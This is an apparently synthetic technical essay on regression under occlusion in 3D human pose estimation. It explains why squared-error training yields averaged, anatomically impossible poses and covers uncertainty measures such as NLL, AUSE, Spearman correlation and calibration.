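# Regression under occlusion: averaged and incoherent predictions, and the use of uncertainty estimates and priors

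## Single-answer regression, occlusion and the measures of error

Regression is the prediction of numbers from data, such as the price of a house from its floor area, the distance to each point in a photograph, or the bend of a person's elbow from a picture. A regression model learns from examples with known answers. A loss function measures how far each prediction is from the known answer, usually as the absolute difference (L1 loss) or its square (L2 loss), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the average loss. Most regression models return a point estimate, which is a single answer for each input with no indication of how far off it might be.

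Single-answer regression works well when the input determines the answer. If a man is photographed sitting at a table with his right hand underneath it, however, the hand could be resting on his thigh, holding a phone or hanging at his side, and the picture would look the same. A point-estimate model still has to output one position. Under a squared-error loss, the best-scoring output is the average of the candidate positions, called the conditional mean, which may be a place where no hand could be.

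Occlusion occurs when an object, another person or the target's own body hides part of the target. It makes depth and object pose harder to estimate, but researchers have studied it most closely in the reconstruction of human bodies and faces from images. A body has many moving joints, and ordinary photographs rarely show all of them.

### From photograph to body surface

Human mesh recovery is the task of estimating a person's 3D pose and body surface from an image. *End-to-end Recovery of Human Shape and Pose* (Kanazawa, Black and colleagues, 2017) introduced a network, also called Human Mesh Recovery, that predicts joint angles and body shape directly from the pixels. Much of the later work kept this design, including Meta's recent model in *SAM 3D Body* (Yang, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026).

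SAM 3D Body takes an image cropped around the person. An encoder turns the crop into a feature map, a grid of vectors that describe each region's contents. A decoder combines this map with an initial guess at the body and camera. A small network then converts the decoder's first output into four groups of numbers, for pose (how each joint turns), surface shape, skeleton and camera. A body model turns these numbers into a 3D surface. In training, an L1 loss compares joint positions with the labels, an L2 loss does the same for the pose and shape numbers, and a penalty discourages joints from bending past their limits.

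The network still outputs a pose for the right wrist when the right hand is not visible in the image, because the pose vector has entries for that wrist and the last layer always fills them in. SAM 3D Body does estimate uncertainty, which it uses to weight the joint losses during training and to switch off a specialised hand decoder when the hands are out of sight, but it gives the user a surface with no uncertainty estimate attached.

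The last step, the parametric body model, is an ordinary function with no image in it. The best known is SMPL. As Kolotouros, Pavlakos and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling for Human Mesh Recovery*, describe it, SMPL takes pose numbers θ and shape numbers β and returns the positions of 6,890 surface points, or vertices; the joints are then fixed weighted sums of those vertices. Shukla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Uncertainty Propagation in 3D Morphable Models*, write the common formula for this family of models, where $v_i'$ is the final position of vertex $i$:

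$$v_i' = \sum_{j} w_{i,j}\, G_j(\theta, J)\,\big(\bar v_i + B_{S,i}(\beta) + B_{E,i}(\psi) + K_{P,i}(\theta)\big)$$

A point on the skin of the forearm starts at its position $\bar v_i$ on an average body in a standard pose. The shape term $B_S$ moves it to fit a taller or heavier person, the expression term $B_E$ accounts for facial expression, and $K_P$ makes a small correction for the way flesh deforms as joints bend. Each joint $j$, whose position in the standard pose comes from $J$, then moves the point by its transformation $G_j$. The weights $w_{i,j}$ blend these transformations, so skin near the elbow follows both the upper arm and the forearm.

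Rotations add up along the limb. An error of 5 degrees at the shoulder moves an elbow 30 cm away by about 2.6 cm and a wrist 60 cm away by about 5.2 cm. Shukla and colleagues base their method on this effect. It also means that uncertainty about a shoulder spreads down that arm to the hand, but not to the other arm.

SMPL's successors include SMPL-X, which adds jointed hands and an expressive face, and FLAME, which covers only the head. SMPL's shape numbers mix bone length with soft tissue. *MHR* (Ferguson, Osman and colleagues, 2025) presents the Momentum Human Rig, which controls skeleton and surface separately. SAM 3D Body uses this rig. In all of these models, the body-size numbers fix the length of each limb, so a network that predicts rotations cannot stretch a forearm from one pose to the next, unlike one that predicts free joint coordinates. The models will still bend an elbow backwards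 if the network predicts that rotation.

### What a single image leaves open

*OAHuman* (2026), a paper on reconstructing partly hidden people, lists the usual causes of missing evidence as other people, objects in the scene and truncation, where part of the body lies outside the picture. Even when every limb is in view, ambiguity arises because a photograph loses depth information and because the model may confuse left limbs with right ones or one person's limbs with another's.

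| Ambiguity | Example | Would more training images remove it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden part | A table covers the wrist | No | A second camera, or a video frame in which the wrist shows |
| Truncation | The feet lie below the picture's edge | No | A wider picture |
| Lost depth | A forearm points towards or away from the camera | Partly, where shading or perspective gives a clue | A second camera or a depth sensor |
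| Left-right confusion | A walker seen from the side in poor light | Often, if the image holds a clue the model has not learned to use | A sharper image or a video |
| Overlapping people | Two wrestlers share one crop | Partly: data can improve the tracing of limbs, but cannot say which person the user wants | A mask or marked joint that picks out the person |

Pierzchlewicz, Cotton and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Hypothesis 3D Human Pose Estimation Metrics Favor Miscalibrated Distributions*, note that a joint's location in the image often fits several positions in space. Suppose a 25 cm forearm spans the equivalent of 20 cm across the image, and the camera is far enough away for perspective to be negligible. By Pythagoras, the wrist is either 15 cm nearer to the camera than the elbow or 15 cm farther from it. These two positions are 30 cm apart but project to the same pixel. Averaging them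 gives a forearm that is parallel to the image plane and only 20 cm long.

More training data can teach a model where a hidden wrist is likely to be, but not where it is in a particular image. For example, a million more photographs of people at tables would teach the model that hands under tables mostly rest on thighs. *ExMR* (2026), a paper on motion capture from video, points out that single-image models cannot use neighbouring frames to resolve an ambiguous pose.

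The labels are another source of error, because nobody measured the true 3D pose in ordinary photographs. Yang and colleagues fit a body model to image points, starting from their own model's prediction and using a prior for plausible poses. They acknowledge that depth ambiguity and occlusion lower the quality of the fits. Their annotators mark heavily occluded joints as not visible. The label for a hidden wrist is therefore an estimate, and training on more of this data can teach a network the biases of the fitting procedure. Yang and colleagues add footage from several synchronised cameras partly for this reason.

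### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers commonly classify uncertainty by whether training data can reduce it. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) popularised the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for this distinction in computer vision. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the observation, as with the wrist behind the table, whose position the pixels do not contain. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model. For example, if a person stands behind a fishing net, a network whose training images contained no nets may badly misplace the wrist even though it is plainly visible through the mesh. Training on a few thousand pictures with nets could correct this error.

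Kendall and Gal tested the distinction on depth estimation. For the aleatoric part, they trained the network to predict its own error variance at each pixel. For the epistemic part, they ran the network 50 times with random units switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and measured how much the predictions varied. They trained on a quarter, a half and all of Make3D, a set of laser-scanned outdoor scenes. Average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while average aleatoric variance barely changed, at 0.506, 0.521 and 0.485. When they applied the fully trained model to indoor scenes from another dataset, epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and aleatoric variance fell slightly to 0.461.

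Given the indoor result, a network that predicts only an error variance may give no warning when an occluder is unfamiliar. The two estimates also overlap more in practice than their definitions imply. Kendall and Gal found that each, used alone, ranked pixels in nearly the same order, and they suggest that when a model represents only one kind of uncertainty, that kind partly compensates for the other. Reading a predicted variance as purely aleatoric would therefore be a mistake.

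Some papers criticize the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" themselves. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a case in which epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under one definition and nearly zero under another. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that is not aleatoric remains after any amount of the usual kind of data, but disappears after a single observation of a different kind. This matters for the wrist under the table, whose position is not inherently random, because a second camera would locate it at once. *JUCAL* (2026) treats the extra measurement as a change to the problem, since adding a feature to the input can shrink the aleatoric part. This reading suits images well because it defines uncertainty as aleatoric only relative to a particular input. The wrist's position is aleatoric given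 this photograph, though another photograph might settle it.

### Measures of distance

The standard score for 3D pose is the mean per-joint position error, MPJPE. It is the straight-line distance between each predicted joint and the true one, averaged over the $K$ joints and usually given in millimetres:

$$\text{MPJPE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat X_k - X_k \rVert$$

Researchers usually align the predicted and true skeletons at the pelvis first, because it is hard to tell from a single image how far the person is from the camera. Averaging the error over all joints can hide the kind of error that occlusion causes. With 15 joints, a pose that is perfect except for one wrist 300 mm out of place has an average error of 20 mm, the same as a pose with every joint off by 20 mm.

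PA-MPJPE is MPJPE computed after Procrustes alignment, which shifts and rotates (and in most implementations rescales) the predicted skeleton to fit the true one as closely as possible. It measures errors in the body's configuration but ignores errors in the direction the body faces. Per-vertex error (PVE) averages the distance over points on the surface instead of the joints, so it reflects errors in body shape and in the twist of a limb. The three measures can differ a good deal. Shukla and colleagues ran the released SAM 3D Body through their own evaluation code on 3DPW, a dataset with motion-capture labels, and obtained an MPJPE of 56.0 mm, a PA-MPJPE of 35.1 mm and a PVE of 67.1 mm.

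Some models return several poses for an image. They are usually scored by minMPJPE, the MPJPE of the pose closest to the truth. If a model returns one pose with the forearm pointing towards the camera and another with it pointing away, and one of them is right, the model gets full credit. But picking the closest pose requires knowing the true one. Adding a pose can also never increase minMPJPE, so a comparison is fair only between models that return the same number of poses.

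### Measures of stated uncertainty

A model that predicts a distribution needs a score for the distribution as a whole. Negative log-likelihood, NLL, is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the true answer. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prediction with centre μ and standard deviation σ, and leaving out a constant, it is

$$\text{NLL} = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma$$

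Suppose the prediction misses the wrist by 10 cm along one axis. A stated σ of 10 cm gives an NLL of 2.8. A σ of 2 cm gives 13.2, a large penalty for overconfidence, and a σ of 50 cm gives 3.9, a smaller penalty for vagueness. NLL can also be used as a training loss, so that a network learns to predict its variance. As a measure, NLL is hard to interpret by itself because it has no natural zero, it changes with the unit of length, and a better score may reflect better positions, better variances or both.

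Rank correlation asks a narrower question: are the predictions with the larger stated uncertainty also the ones with the larger errors? Spearman's coefficient replaces both lists by their ranks and compares those. It is 1 when the orders agree completely, 0 when there is no monotonic relation and −1 when one order reverses the other. Without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. What goes into the list matters. A model that always states high uncertainty for wrists and low uncertainty for hips will score above zero over all joints together, since wrists are harder, even if its uncertainty never depends on the image.

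The area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE) comes from optical flow, the estimation of how each pixel moves between two video frames. *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues, 2018) defined it as the area between two curves, each showing the average error of the remaining predictions as more are removed. Predictions are removed a fraction at a time, starting with those with the highest stated uncertainty for one curve and those with the largest true errors for the other, called the oracle curve. A lower AUSE is better. For one of the paper's networks, discarding the most uncertain 20% of pixels halved the average error.

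An example with five wrists shows how the two ranking measures differ. Suppose their errors are 20, 40, 60, 100 and 280 mm, with a mean of 100 mm. The oracle removes the 280 mm case first, which leaves a mean of 55 mm. A model that wrongly ranks the 100 mm case above the 280 mm case removes the 100 mm case first, which leaves a mean of 100 mm, 45 mm above the oracle's. Its Spearman coefficient is 0.9. A model that instead swaps the 20 mm and 40 mm cases has the same coefficient, but its largest gap from the oracle's curve is 20 mm.

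Papers disagree on whether to use AUSE or Spearman. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) compared four measures on synthetic data and on depth from stereo images, found AUSE more robust and advised against Spearman. *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) preferred Spearman, because a more accurate model can get a lower AUSE without ranking its errors any better. In the wrist example, halving all five errors while keeping the same mistake in the order reduces the gap from 45 to 22.5 mm. Dividing both curves by their starting value removes this effect. Recent papers often report both measures, as *U2Flow* (2026) does for optical flow, and that seems safer.

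### Coverage and calibration

Neither ranking measure tests whether the stated uncertainty is the right size. That requires coverage, the share of cases in which a stated region contains the true value. Under the usual definition of calibration for regression, given in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018), a 90% interval should contain the true value about 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The 90% is the share of the model's predicted probability that lies inside the interval, and *Calibrated Prediction Intervals for Neural Network Regressors* (2018) stresses that the true value need not fall inside that often.

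A model might draw two regions for each of 200 hidden wrists, one at 50% confidence and one at 90%. If the 50% regions contain the wrist 70 times (35%) and the 90% regions 140 times (70%), coverage falls short by 15 and 20 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap, here 17.5 points, or 0.175. Both regions are too small, so the model is overconfident, but ECE alone doesn't show this because regions that are too large can give the same value. Coverage of 75% and 100%, for example, would give gaps of 25 and 10 points, which also average 17.5.

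Real evaluations check calibration at many confidence levels. For 3D pose, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues draw 200 poses from a model for each input, take the median position of every joint, and record how far each sample lies from it. They then compare the true joint's distance from that median with the 200 sample distances. In a calibrated model, the true distance falls within the smallest half of them 50% of the time, within the smallest nine tenths 90% of the time, and so on. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. A model whose samples cluster so tightly that the true joint always lies farther from the median than all of them would score about 0.5. The procedure summarises the joints by their median curve, which matters for occlusion because good calibration at the hips and shoulders can hide poor calibration at a wrist.

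Good ranking does not guarantee calibration. In the five-wrist example, suppose each error lies along one axis and a model predicts standard deviations of 5, 10, 15, 25 and 70 mm, each exactly a quarter of the error. Its ranking is perfect, with a Spearman coefficient of 1 and an AUSE of 0. But a Gaussian 90% interval extends only 1.64 standard deviations to each side, or 41% of the distance to the truth, so all five intervals miss. If every predicted deviation were ten times larger, the ranking scores would stay the same, but even the 50% intervals would contain all five wrists, when they should contain about half. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) notes that any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the Spearman coefficient unchanged. *CUAHN-VIO* (2022), a paper on camera-based navigation, similarly warns that sparsification plots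 can coincide for one method that understates its uncertainty and another that overstates it.

A model could also fail in the reverse way, by ignoring the image and always predicting the spread of wrist positions found in the whole population. Its regions would have the right coverage but would be useless, because they would be as large for a wrist in plain view as for one under a table. Coverage also depends on which cases are counted. If four fifths of the joints are visible and their 90% regions contain the true position 97.5% of the time, while the regions for the hidden fifth contain it only 60% of the time, overall coverage is exactly 90%.

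## Why the best single guess can be an impossible pose

Squared error favours the average of the possible answers, whether a model is predicting house prices or wrist positions. Averaging is a bigger problem for body poses because bones have fixed lengths, and the average of two valid skeletons usually doesn't preserve them.

### Squared error and the conditional mean

Let $Y$ be the quantity to predict, such as the depth of a wrist, and let $x$ be the image. Several scenes could have produced $x$, so $Y$ can still take a range of values. Call their mean $m = E[Y \mid x]$, and suppose the model outputs the number $a$. Write the error $Y - a$ as $(Y - m) + (m - a)$, square it and take the expectation. The cross term vanishes because $Y - m$ averages to zero, which leaves

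$$E[(Y-a)^2 \mid x] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) + (m-a)^2$$

The first term is the spread of the answers consistent with the image, and it does not depend on $a$. The second term is zero only when $a = m$, so the conditional mean is the single best output. The squared error for a whole skeleton is a sum over coordinates, so the same argument applies to each one. A real network only approximates $m$, and its size and training data limit how closely.

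The derivation does not require $m$ to be a possible answer. *Mixture density networks* (Bishop, 1994) points out that the average of several correct values need not be correct, and proposes networks that predict a whole distribution instead.

The same algebra shows what happens as an occluder removes evidence. Over a whole dataset of images $X$, the variance of the true values splits into two parts:

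$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X])$$

The variance of the ideal predictions equals the variance of the true values minus the average variance that remains once the image is known. Suppose wrist heights in a dataset have a standard deviation of 20 cm (a variance of 400). If clear images leave an average variance of 4, the predictions have a standard deviation of 19.9 cm. If occlusion raises the remaining variance to 300, the standard deviation of the predictions falls to 10 cm. If nothing visible is related to the wrist's height, then $E[Y \mid X] = E[Y]$, and the best network predicts the population average for everyone.

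Occlusion rarely removes all the evidence about a joint. If a wrist is hidden but the elbow is visible, the elbow still narrows down where the wrist could be, and the network predicts the average wrist position among people in its training data whose elbows looked similar. In the extreme case, where a person is entirely hidden and could be facing in any direction, the average position of each shoulder is on the body's midline, so the predicted shoulder width is zero.

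### A forearm with two possible depths

Suppose the 25 cm forearm from the earlier example appears 15 cm long in the image. The wrist is then either 20 cm nearer to the camera than the elbow or 20 cm farther away.

If the two positions are equally likely, the mean depth is 0. The predicted forearm is then parallel to the image plane and 15 cm long, which is 10 cm too short. Its depth is off by 20 cm in either case, so the expected squared error is 400 cm². A model that predicted one of the two possible positions would be exactly right half the time and off by 40 cm the other half, so its expected squared error would be 800 cm².

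Better evidence reduces the shortening but doesn't remove it. If shading makes the nearer position 80% likely, the mean lies 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12 cm nearer than the elbow, and the forearm is √(15² + 12²) ≈ 19.2 cm long. The expected squared error is 256 cm², against 320 cm² for always choosing the likelier position. In general, if the likelier position has probability $p$, always choosing it gives an expected squared error of $1600(1-p)$ cm², while averaging gives $1600\,p(1-p)$ cm², which is smaller for every $p$ below 1. Even at $p = 0.95$, the mean gives a forearm only 23.4 cm long.

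### Why fixed bones put the average out of reach

In *ManiPose*, Rommel, Letzelter and colleagues (2023) generalised this from one bone to a skeleton. They study lifting, in which one network locates the joints in the image and a second converts those 2D points into 3D positions. They prove two propositions.

Proposition 4.1 describes the set of possible poses. With the root joint, usually the pelvis, fixed at the origin, a joint attached to it by a rigid bone lies on a sphere whose radius is the bone's length, so two angles locate it. Each further joint lies on a sphere centred on the previous joint and needs two more angles, so a skeleton with $J$ joints needs $2(J-1)$ angles. For the 17-joint skeleton that Rommel and colleagues use, that makes 32 angles, while the 16 joints other than the root have 48 coordinates. The valid poses therefore form a curved, 32-dimensional surface (a manifold)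 inside a 48-dimensional space. The surface of a globe is similarly a curved, two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space, and a straight line between two points on it passes through the inside of the globe.

Proposition 4.2 shows that the mean leaves this surface. Let $b$ be the vector from a joint to the next one along the limb, and $s$ the bone's true length. The squared length $\lVert b \rVert^2$ is a strictly convex function of $b$. Jensen's inequality says that such a function, evaluated at an average, is smaller than the average of the function's values, unless there was only one value to begin with. Every possible $b$ has the same squared length, $s^2$, so

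$$\lVert E[b \mid x] \rVert^2 < E\big[\lVert b \rVert^2 \mid x\big] = s^2$$

The predicted bone is shorter than the real one. Because it is an average, its squared length is $s^2 - V$, where $s$ is the real length and $V$ is the total variance of $b$ given the image. In the forearm example, $s$ is 25 cm, so a variance of 400 cm² gives a predicted length of √(625 − 400) = 15 cm, and a variance of 256 cm² gives √(625 − 256) ≈ 19.2 cm.

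The inequality holds for any uncertainty about a bone's direction, including the kind that occlusion causes. If a forearm under a table could point in any downward direction with equal probability, its average would point straight down and be 12.5 cm long, half its true length. Uncertainty within a single narrow range of directions shortens the average much less. If the forearm's possible directions lie in one plane with a spread of about 13 degrees, the average is only 2.5% shorter than the true length.

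Rommel and colleagues assume that the pose as a whole is uncertain, so their conclusion that every bone shrinks is slightly too strong. A bone whose direction the image fully determines has $V = 0$ and keeps its length. The main conclusion still holds, because one shortened bone is enough to make the pose impossible. Under occlusion, one would expect the hidden arm to shrink but not the visible one.

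### The one-joint simulation

To test whether trained networks behave this way, Rommel and colleagues simulated a single bone of length 1 in two dimensions. One end is fixed, so the other end lies on a circle. The network receives the free end's horizontal coordinate and must predict both coordinates. Two thirds of the bones point about 60 degrees upwards and one third point about 60 degrees downwards, with a spread of about 13 degrees around each direction. Both groups have horizontal coordinates near 0.5, so the input rarely shows which group a bone belongs to.

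The experiment compares three types of small network trained on 1,000 examples. The first predicts the position directly. The second predicts an angle, so its output always lies on the circle. The third, a simplified ManiPose, predicts two angles and a probability for each. The results are averages over five random seeds, which set the starting weights.

| Network | Mean distance error | Distance from the circle |
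|---|---|---|
| One position | 0.753 ± 0.008 | 0.42 ± 0.01 |
| One angle | 0.777 ± 0.027 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Two angles with probabilities | 0.752 ± 0.012 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

The distances from the circle agree with the theory. For an input of 0.5, the true positions are (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), and their weighted mean is (0.5, 0.29). That point is 0.58 from the centre, so it lies 0.42 inside the circle, as the position network's prediction did.

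The differences in error are much weaker evidence. The angle network's error is 0.024 higher than the position network's, but its results vary by 0.027 between seeds. The position and two-angle networks differ by 0.001, far less than the variation in either. The first version of the paper gave one value per network and no spread, and the two-angle network had a clear lead, at 0.733 against 0.748. That lead disappeared in the averages over five seeds. A larger simulation with two bones in three dimensions has the same pattern. The errors are 1.152 for positions, 1.166 for angles and 1.149 for several angles, with spreads of 0.021 to 0.036, but only the position network's bones change length.

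The two numbers in the last row of the table describe different outputs. The distance is 0.00 because each of the two angles gives a point on the circle. For the error, however, Rommel and colleagues state in the first version that they averaged the two points, weighted by their probabilities, and the later figure of 0.752 fits the same procedure. With probabilities of two thirds and one third, that average is again (0.5, 0.29), well inside the circle, so an equal error was to be expected. The simulation does show that the network found both true positions and their correct odds, which the single-answer networks cannot express.

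### Winner-takes-all training

ManiPose learns to propose several poses by a method called winner-takes-all. Each of the network's output heads predicts a complete pose, and for every training example the loss adjusts only the head whose pose is closest to the true one. A second loss trains a score for each head, which estimates the probability that its pose will be the closest.

In the forearm example, two heads might start by predicting depths of +3 and −2 cm. Whenever the true depth is +20, the first head is closer and moves up, while the second doesn't change. Whenever it is −20, the second head moves down. After enough examples, the heads settle near +20 and −20, and at odds of 80:20 their scores settle near 0.8 and 0.2. An ordinary squared-error loss would pull a single head towards both depths.

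The method reduces averaging but doesn't eliminate it, because each head still summarises all the answers assigned to it. With three possible wrist positions and two heads, one head has to cover two positions. But the winning head is the one with the lowest error over the whole body, so each head learns left and right arm poses that occur together.

### Results on real poses

Rommel and colleagues tested the full model on Human3.6M, a dataset of seven actors performing 15 indoor activities in front of motion-capture cameras. They first checked that the theory's assumptions hold in this dataset. The recorded bones keep their lengths, and the distribution of true depths has several peaks for some image positions.

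ManiPose builds on MixSTE, a 2022 network that predicts joint positions from a clip of 243 frames. ManiPose predicts one set of bone lengths for the clip and five sets of joint rotations per frame. The researchers also trained versions with parts removed. Bone-length variation is the standard deviation of each bone's predicted length over a clip, averaged over the bones.

| Network | Answers | MPJPE (mm) | Bone-length variation (mm) |
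|---|---|---|---|
| MixSTE (positions) | 1 | 40.9 | 9.9 |
| MixSTE with a penalty on varying lengths | 1 | 42.3 | 7.3 |
| Rotations with shared bone lengths | 1 | 44.6 | 0.5 |
| ManiPose, average of its answers | 5 | 42.1 | 0.8 |
| ManiPose, closest of its answers | 5 | 39.1 | 0.5 |

Among the single-answer networks, those with more consistent bone lengths had larger position errors, as the theory predicts for squared error. ManiPose had a smaller error than MixSTE only when the true pose was used to pick the closest of its five answers. The error of its averaged answer was 1.2 mm larger than MixSTE's. On a second dataset, MPI-INF-3DHP, P-STMO was the most accurate network, with an error of 32.2 mm and a bone-length variation of 11.3 mm. ManiPose had a variation of only 1.3 mm there, but its error was 37.7 mm for the average and 34.6 mm for the closest answer. These benchmark scores are now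 out of date, but the propositions do not depend on which network is current.

Other details fit the averaging account. MixSTE's bone lengths varied most between elbow and wrist and between knee and foot, and its depth errors were twice its errors in the other directions. Ambiguity may not be the only cause, though. Rommel and colleagues fed the networks joints that another network had detected in the images, and detection errors could also make bone lengths fluctuate. In the rotation network, an error at the shoulder also shifts everything down to the hand, which may account for some of its extra 3.7 mm.

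The measure of variation also misses some errors, because it only detects bones that change length during a clip. A forearm that stayed at an implausibly short 15 cm in every frame would get a perfect score.

### Losses that use plain distance

The proofs so far are for squared error. MPJPE and many training losses use unsquared distance, for which the best single guess is different.

For a single number, the median minimises the expected absolute error, just as the mean minimises the expected squared error (*Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026). With the forearm at odds of 80:20, moving the prediction 1 cm nearer to the camera reduces the error by 1 cm in 80% of cases and increases it by 1 cm in the other 20%. The expected error therefore keeps falling until the prediction reaches the likelier position, where it is 8 cm, compared with 12.8 cm at the mean. A model trained on unsquared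 distance would thus predict a full 25 cm forearm and be right four times out of five.

In three dimensions, the point with the smallest expected distance is called the geometric median. *$L^1$ Estimation* (2023) notes that it has no general formula. If each possible position pulls on the prediction with a force equal to its probability, regardless of distance, the median is the point where the forces balance. A position with more than half of the probability pulls harder than all the others combined, so the median lies exactly on it.

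When the two wrist positions are equally likely, minimizing plain distance does not give a single best guess, because every depth from 20 cm nearer to 20 cm farther has the same expected error of 20 cm. *Nonparametric Multivariate L1-median Regression Estimation with Functional Covariates* (2013) gives the condition for a unique median, which is that the possible answers must not all lie on one straight line, as two positions always do. Real images also leave some sideways uncertainty, which breaks the tie, but the best guess is still the 15 cm forearm if the answers are spread symmetrically around a centre. The geometric median then equals the mean, a fact that *Efficient and fast estimation of the geometric median in Hilbert spaces* (2011) uses for certain random processes.

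Even a slight imbalance in the odds changes this. Suppose the wrist may also be 3 cm off to the side, in any direction. At odds of 60:40, the mean lies 4 cm nearer to the camera than the elbow, and the geometric median about 17 cm nearer, which makes the forearm almost 23 cm long. So the guess that minimizes plain distance is usually close to the likelier answer, and is close to the average only when the odds are nearly even.

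This weakens Rommel and colleagues' conclusion that a single-answer model restricted to valid skeletons will always do worse on MPJPE than an unrestricted one. They prove this for squared error, and their appendix extends it to MPJPE only if the error distances vary little compared with their average. That condition holds for the forearm at even odds, where the mean is always 20 cm from the truth, but not in their simulation, where the standard deviation of the position network's errors should be about 35% of the average error.

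In the simulation, a network that always placed the bone's end in the upper position would keep it on the circle. Its mean error would be about 0.56, because it would be right two thirds of the time and off by about 1.69 otherwise. All three trained networks had mean errors of around 0.75. They did worse because the test measured plain distance, whereas the two single-answer networks minimised squared error during training and the two-angle network's answers were averaged. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) warns that comparisons can be badly misleading when the score does not match the quantity the forecaster was asked for.

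On the real data, however, MixSTE's bone lengths varied by 9.9 mm even though its main training loss is a weighted plain distance. Near-even odds between possible poses, detection noise and imperfect training could each explain part of that variation, but the published figures do not separate their effects.

### Medians taken part by part

MPJPE adds up the errors of separate joints, so the best single guess takes the median for each joint on its own, and those medians can come from different poses. For example, a person's hands might both be hidden behind a counter, with three equally likely pairs of heights for the left and right hand, in centimetres above the lap: (0, 0), (10, 50) and (50, 10). The median for each hand is 10, so the best guess is (10, 10). One hand is raised to 50 cm in two of the three poses, but the best guess has neither hand that high and matches none of the three.

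If one pose has more than half of the probability, it contains the median of every joint, so the prediction does not mix joints from different poses. Mixing requires at least three candidate poses, or two that are equally likely. It is most likely when much of the body is hidden, because many different poses then remain possible.

An L1 loss on a hand's coordinates treats each of the three separately, so the best guess can also combine the height of one possible hand position with the depth of another. This guess is the componentwise median, which takes the middle value of each coordinate in turn. *Multivariate Medians for Image and Shape Analysis* (2019) distinguishes it from the geometric median. SAM 3D Body combines L1 and L2 loss terms, so its ideal prediction is neither a pure median nor a pure mean.

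### Averaging rotations instead of positions

A network that outputs joint rotations for a parametric body model cannot shorten a forearm by averaging, but it still averages, which causes other errors.

Measured as an angle, the forearm in the example tilts 53 degrees out of the image plane, either towards the camera or away from it. At even odds, the mean angle is 0. The forearm keeps its 25 cm but lies flat, so it appears 25 cm long in an image where the real one appears 15 cm long. The wrist is now 22.4 cm from both true positions, farther than the impossible average was. The odds of 80:20 allow a fuller comparison:

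| Prediction at 80:20 | Forearm length | Length in the image | Expected squared error | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean position | 19.2 cm | 15 cm | 256 cm² | 12.8 cm |
| Mean angle | 25 cm | 21.2 cm | 296 cm² | 14.1 cm |
| Likelier position | 25 cm | 15 cm | 320 cm² | 8.0 cm |

Averaging the angles gives a plausible arm pose that does not match the photograph. The angle network in the simulation has the same problem. It was trained with squared error on the resulting position, and the point on the circle that minimises this error is at 30 degrees, between the two true directions of 60 and −60 degrees.

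A loss that compares predicted joints with their image positions would penalise a visible mismatch of this kind, but it would not help with a hidden wrist, which has no image position to compare.

Angles can also average badly because they wrap around. If a silhouette could show a person facing the camera or facing away, the possible headings are 0 and 180 degrees, and their mean of 90 degrees would have the person standing sideways. Headings of 170 and −170 degrees are only 20 degrees apart, but their plain average is 0, which is the opposite direction. ManiPose avoids the jump at 180 degrees by representing each rotation with six numbers that change smoothly as the joint turns, but the average of two distant rotations is still a third rotation that matches neither.

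In *Meta-Learned Adaptive Optimization for Robust Human Mesh Recovery with Uncertainty-Aware Parameter Updates*, Mandal, Sharma and Galeotti (2026) describe averaged solutions as a weakness of regressors that predict SMPL's pose and shape, particularly under occlusion. They state this as background, not as a measured result. Checking bone lengths would not reveal averaging in such models. It would show up as a limb that does not line up with the image, or a hidden limb whose position suits neither the rest of the body nor its surroundings. If a hand is equally likely to be resting on a table or lying just beneath it, a rotation halfway between the two puts the hand inside the tabletop, even though the arm is the right length.

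## Training a network to predict its own error

A network trained on any of the losses described so far outputs a position for the wrist under the table but doesn't indicate that the position is a compromise. In heteroscedastic regression, the network also predicts a variance for each number it outputs, and this variance depends on the input. Its square root, the standard deviation σ, serves as an error bar. The network might predict a σ of 2 cm for a wrist in plain view and 20 cm for a hidden one.

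Training images come with one position label per joint but no label for the right size of error bar. The loss function lets the network learn that size from the position labels.

### The Gaussian loss and its best variance

The usual loss is the NLL of a Gaussian, with a mean μ and a variance σ² that both depend on the input $x$:

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x)$$

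The first term is the squared error divided by twice the variance. The network can reduce it by predicting more accurately or by predicting a larger variance. The second term penalizes larger variance by adding log 2, or about 0.69, each time σ doubles. Without it, the network could bring the loss close to zero by predicting an enormous variance everywhere.

To find the variance at which the two terms balance, fix an input $x$ and let $D = E[(Y-\mu)^2 \mid x]$ be the expected squared error there. The expected loss is

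$$\frac{D}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$$

Its derivative with respect to σ² is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{D}{2\sigma^4} = \frac{\sigma^2 - D}{2\sigma^4}$$

which is negative when σ² is below $D$ and positive when it is above. The best variance is therefore $\sigma^2 = D$, the expected squared error at that input. If $D$ is 400 cm², a σ of 20 cm gives an expected loss of 3.50. A σ of 10 cm gives 4.30, and a σ of 40 cm gives 3.81.

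With the best variance, the expected loss is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\log D$, which is smallest when $D$ is smallest. The previous section showed that $D$ is smallest when μ is the conditional mean $m$, so adding a variance output does not change the position that an ideal network predicts.

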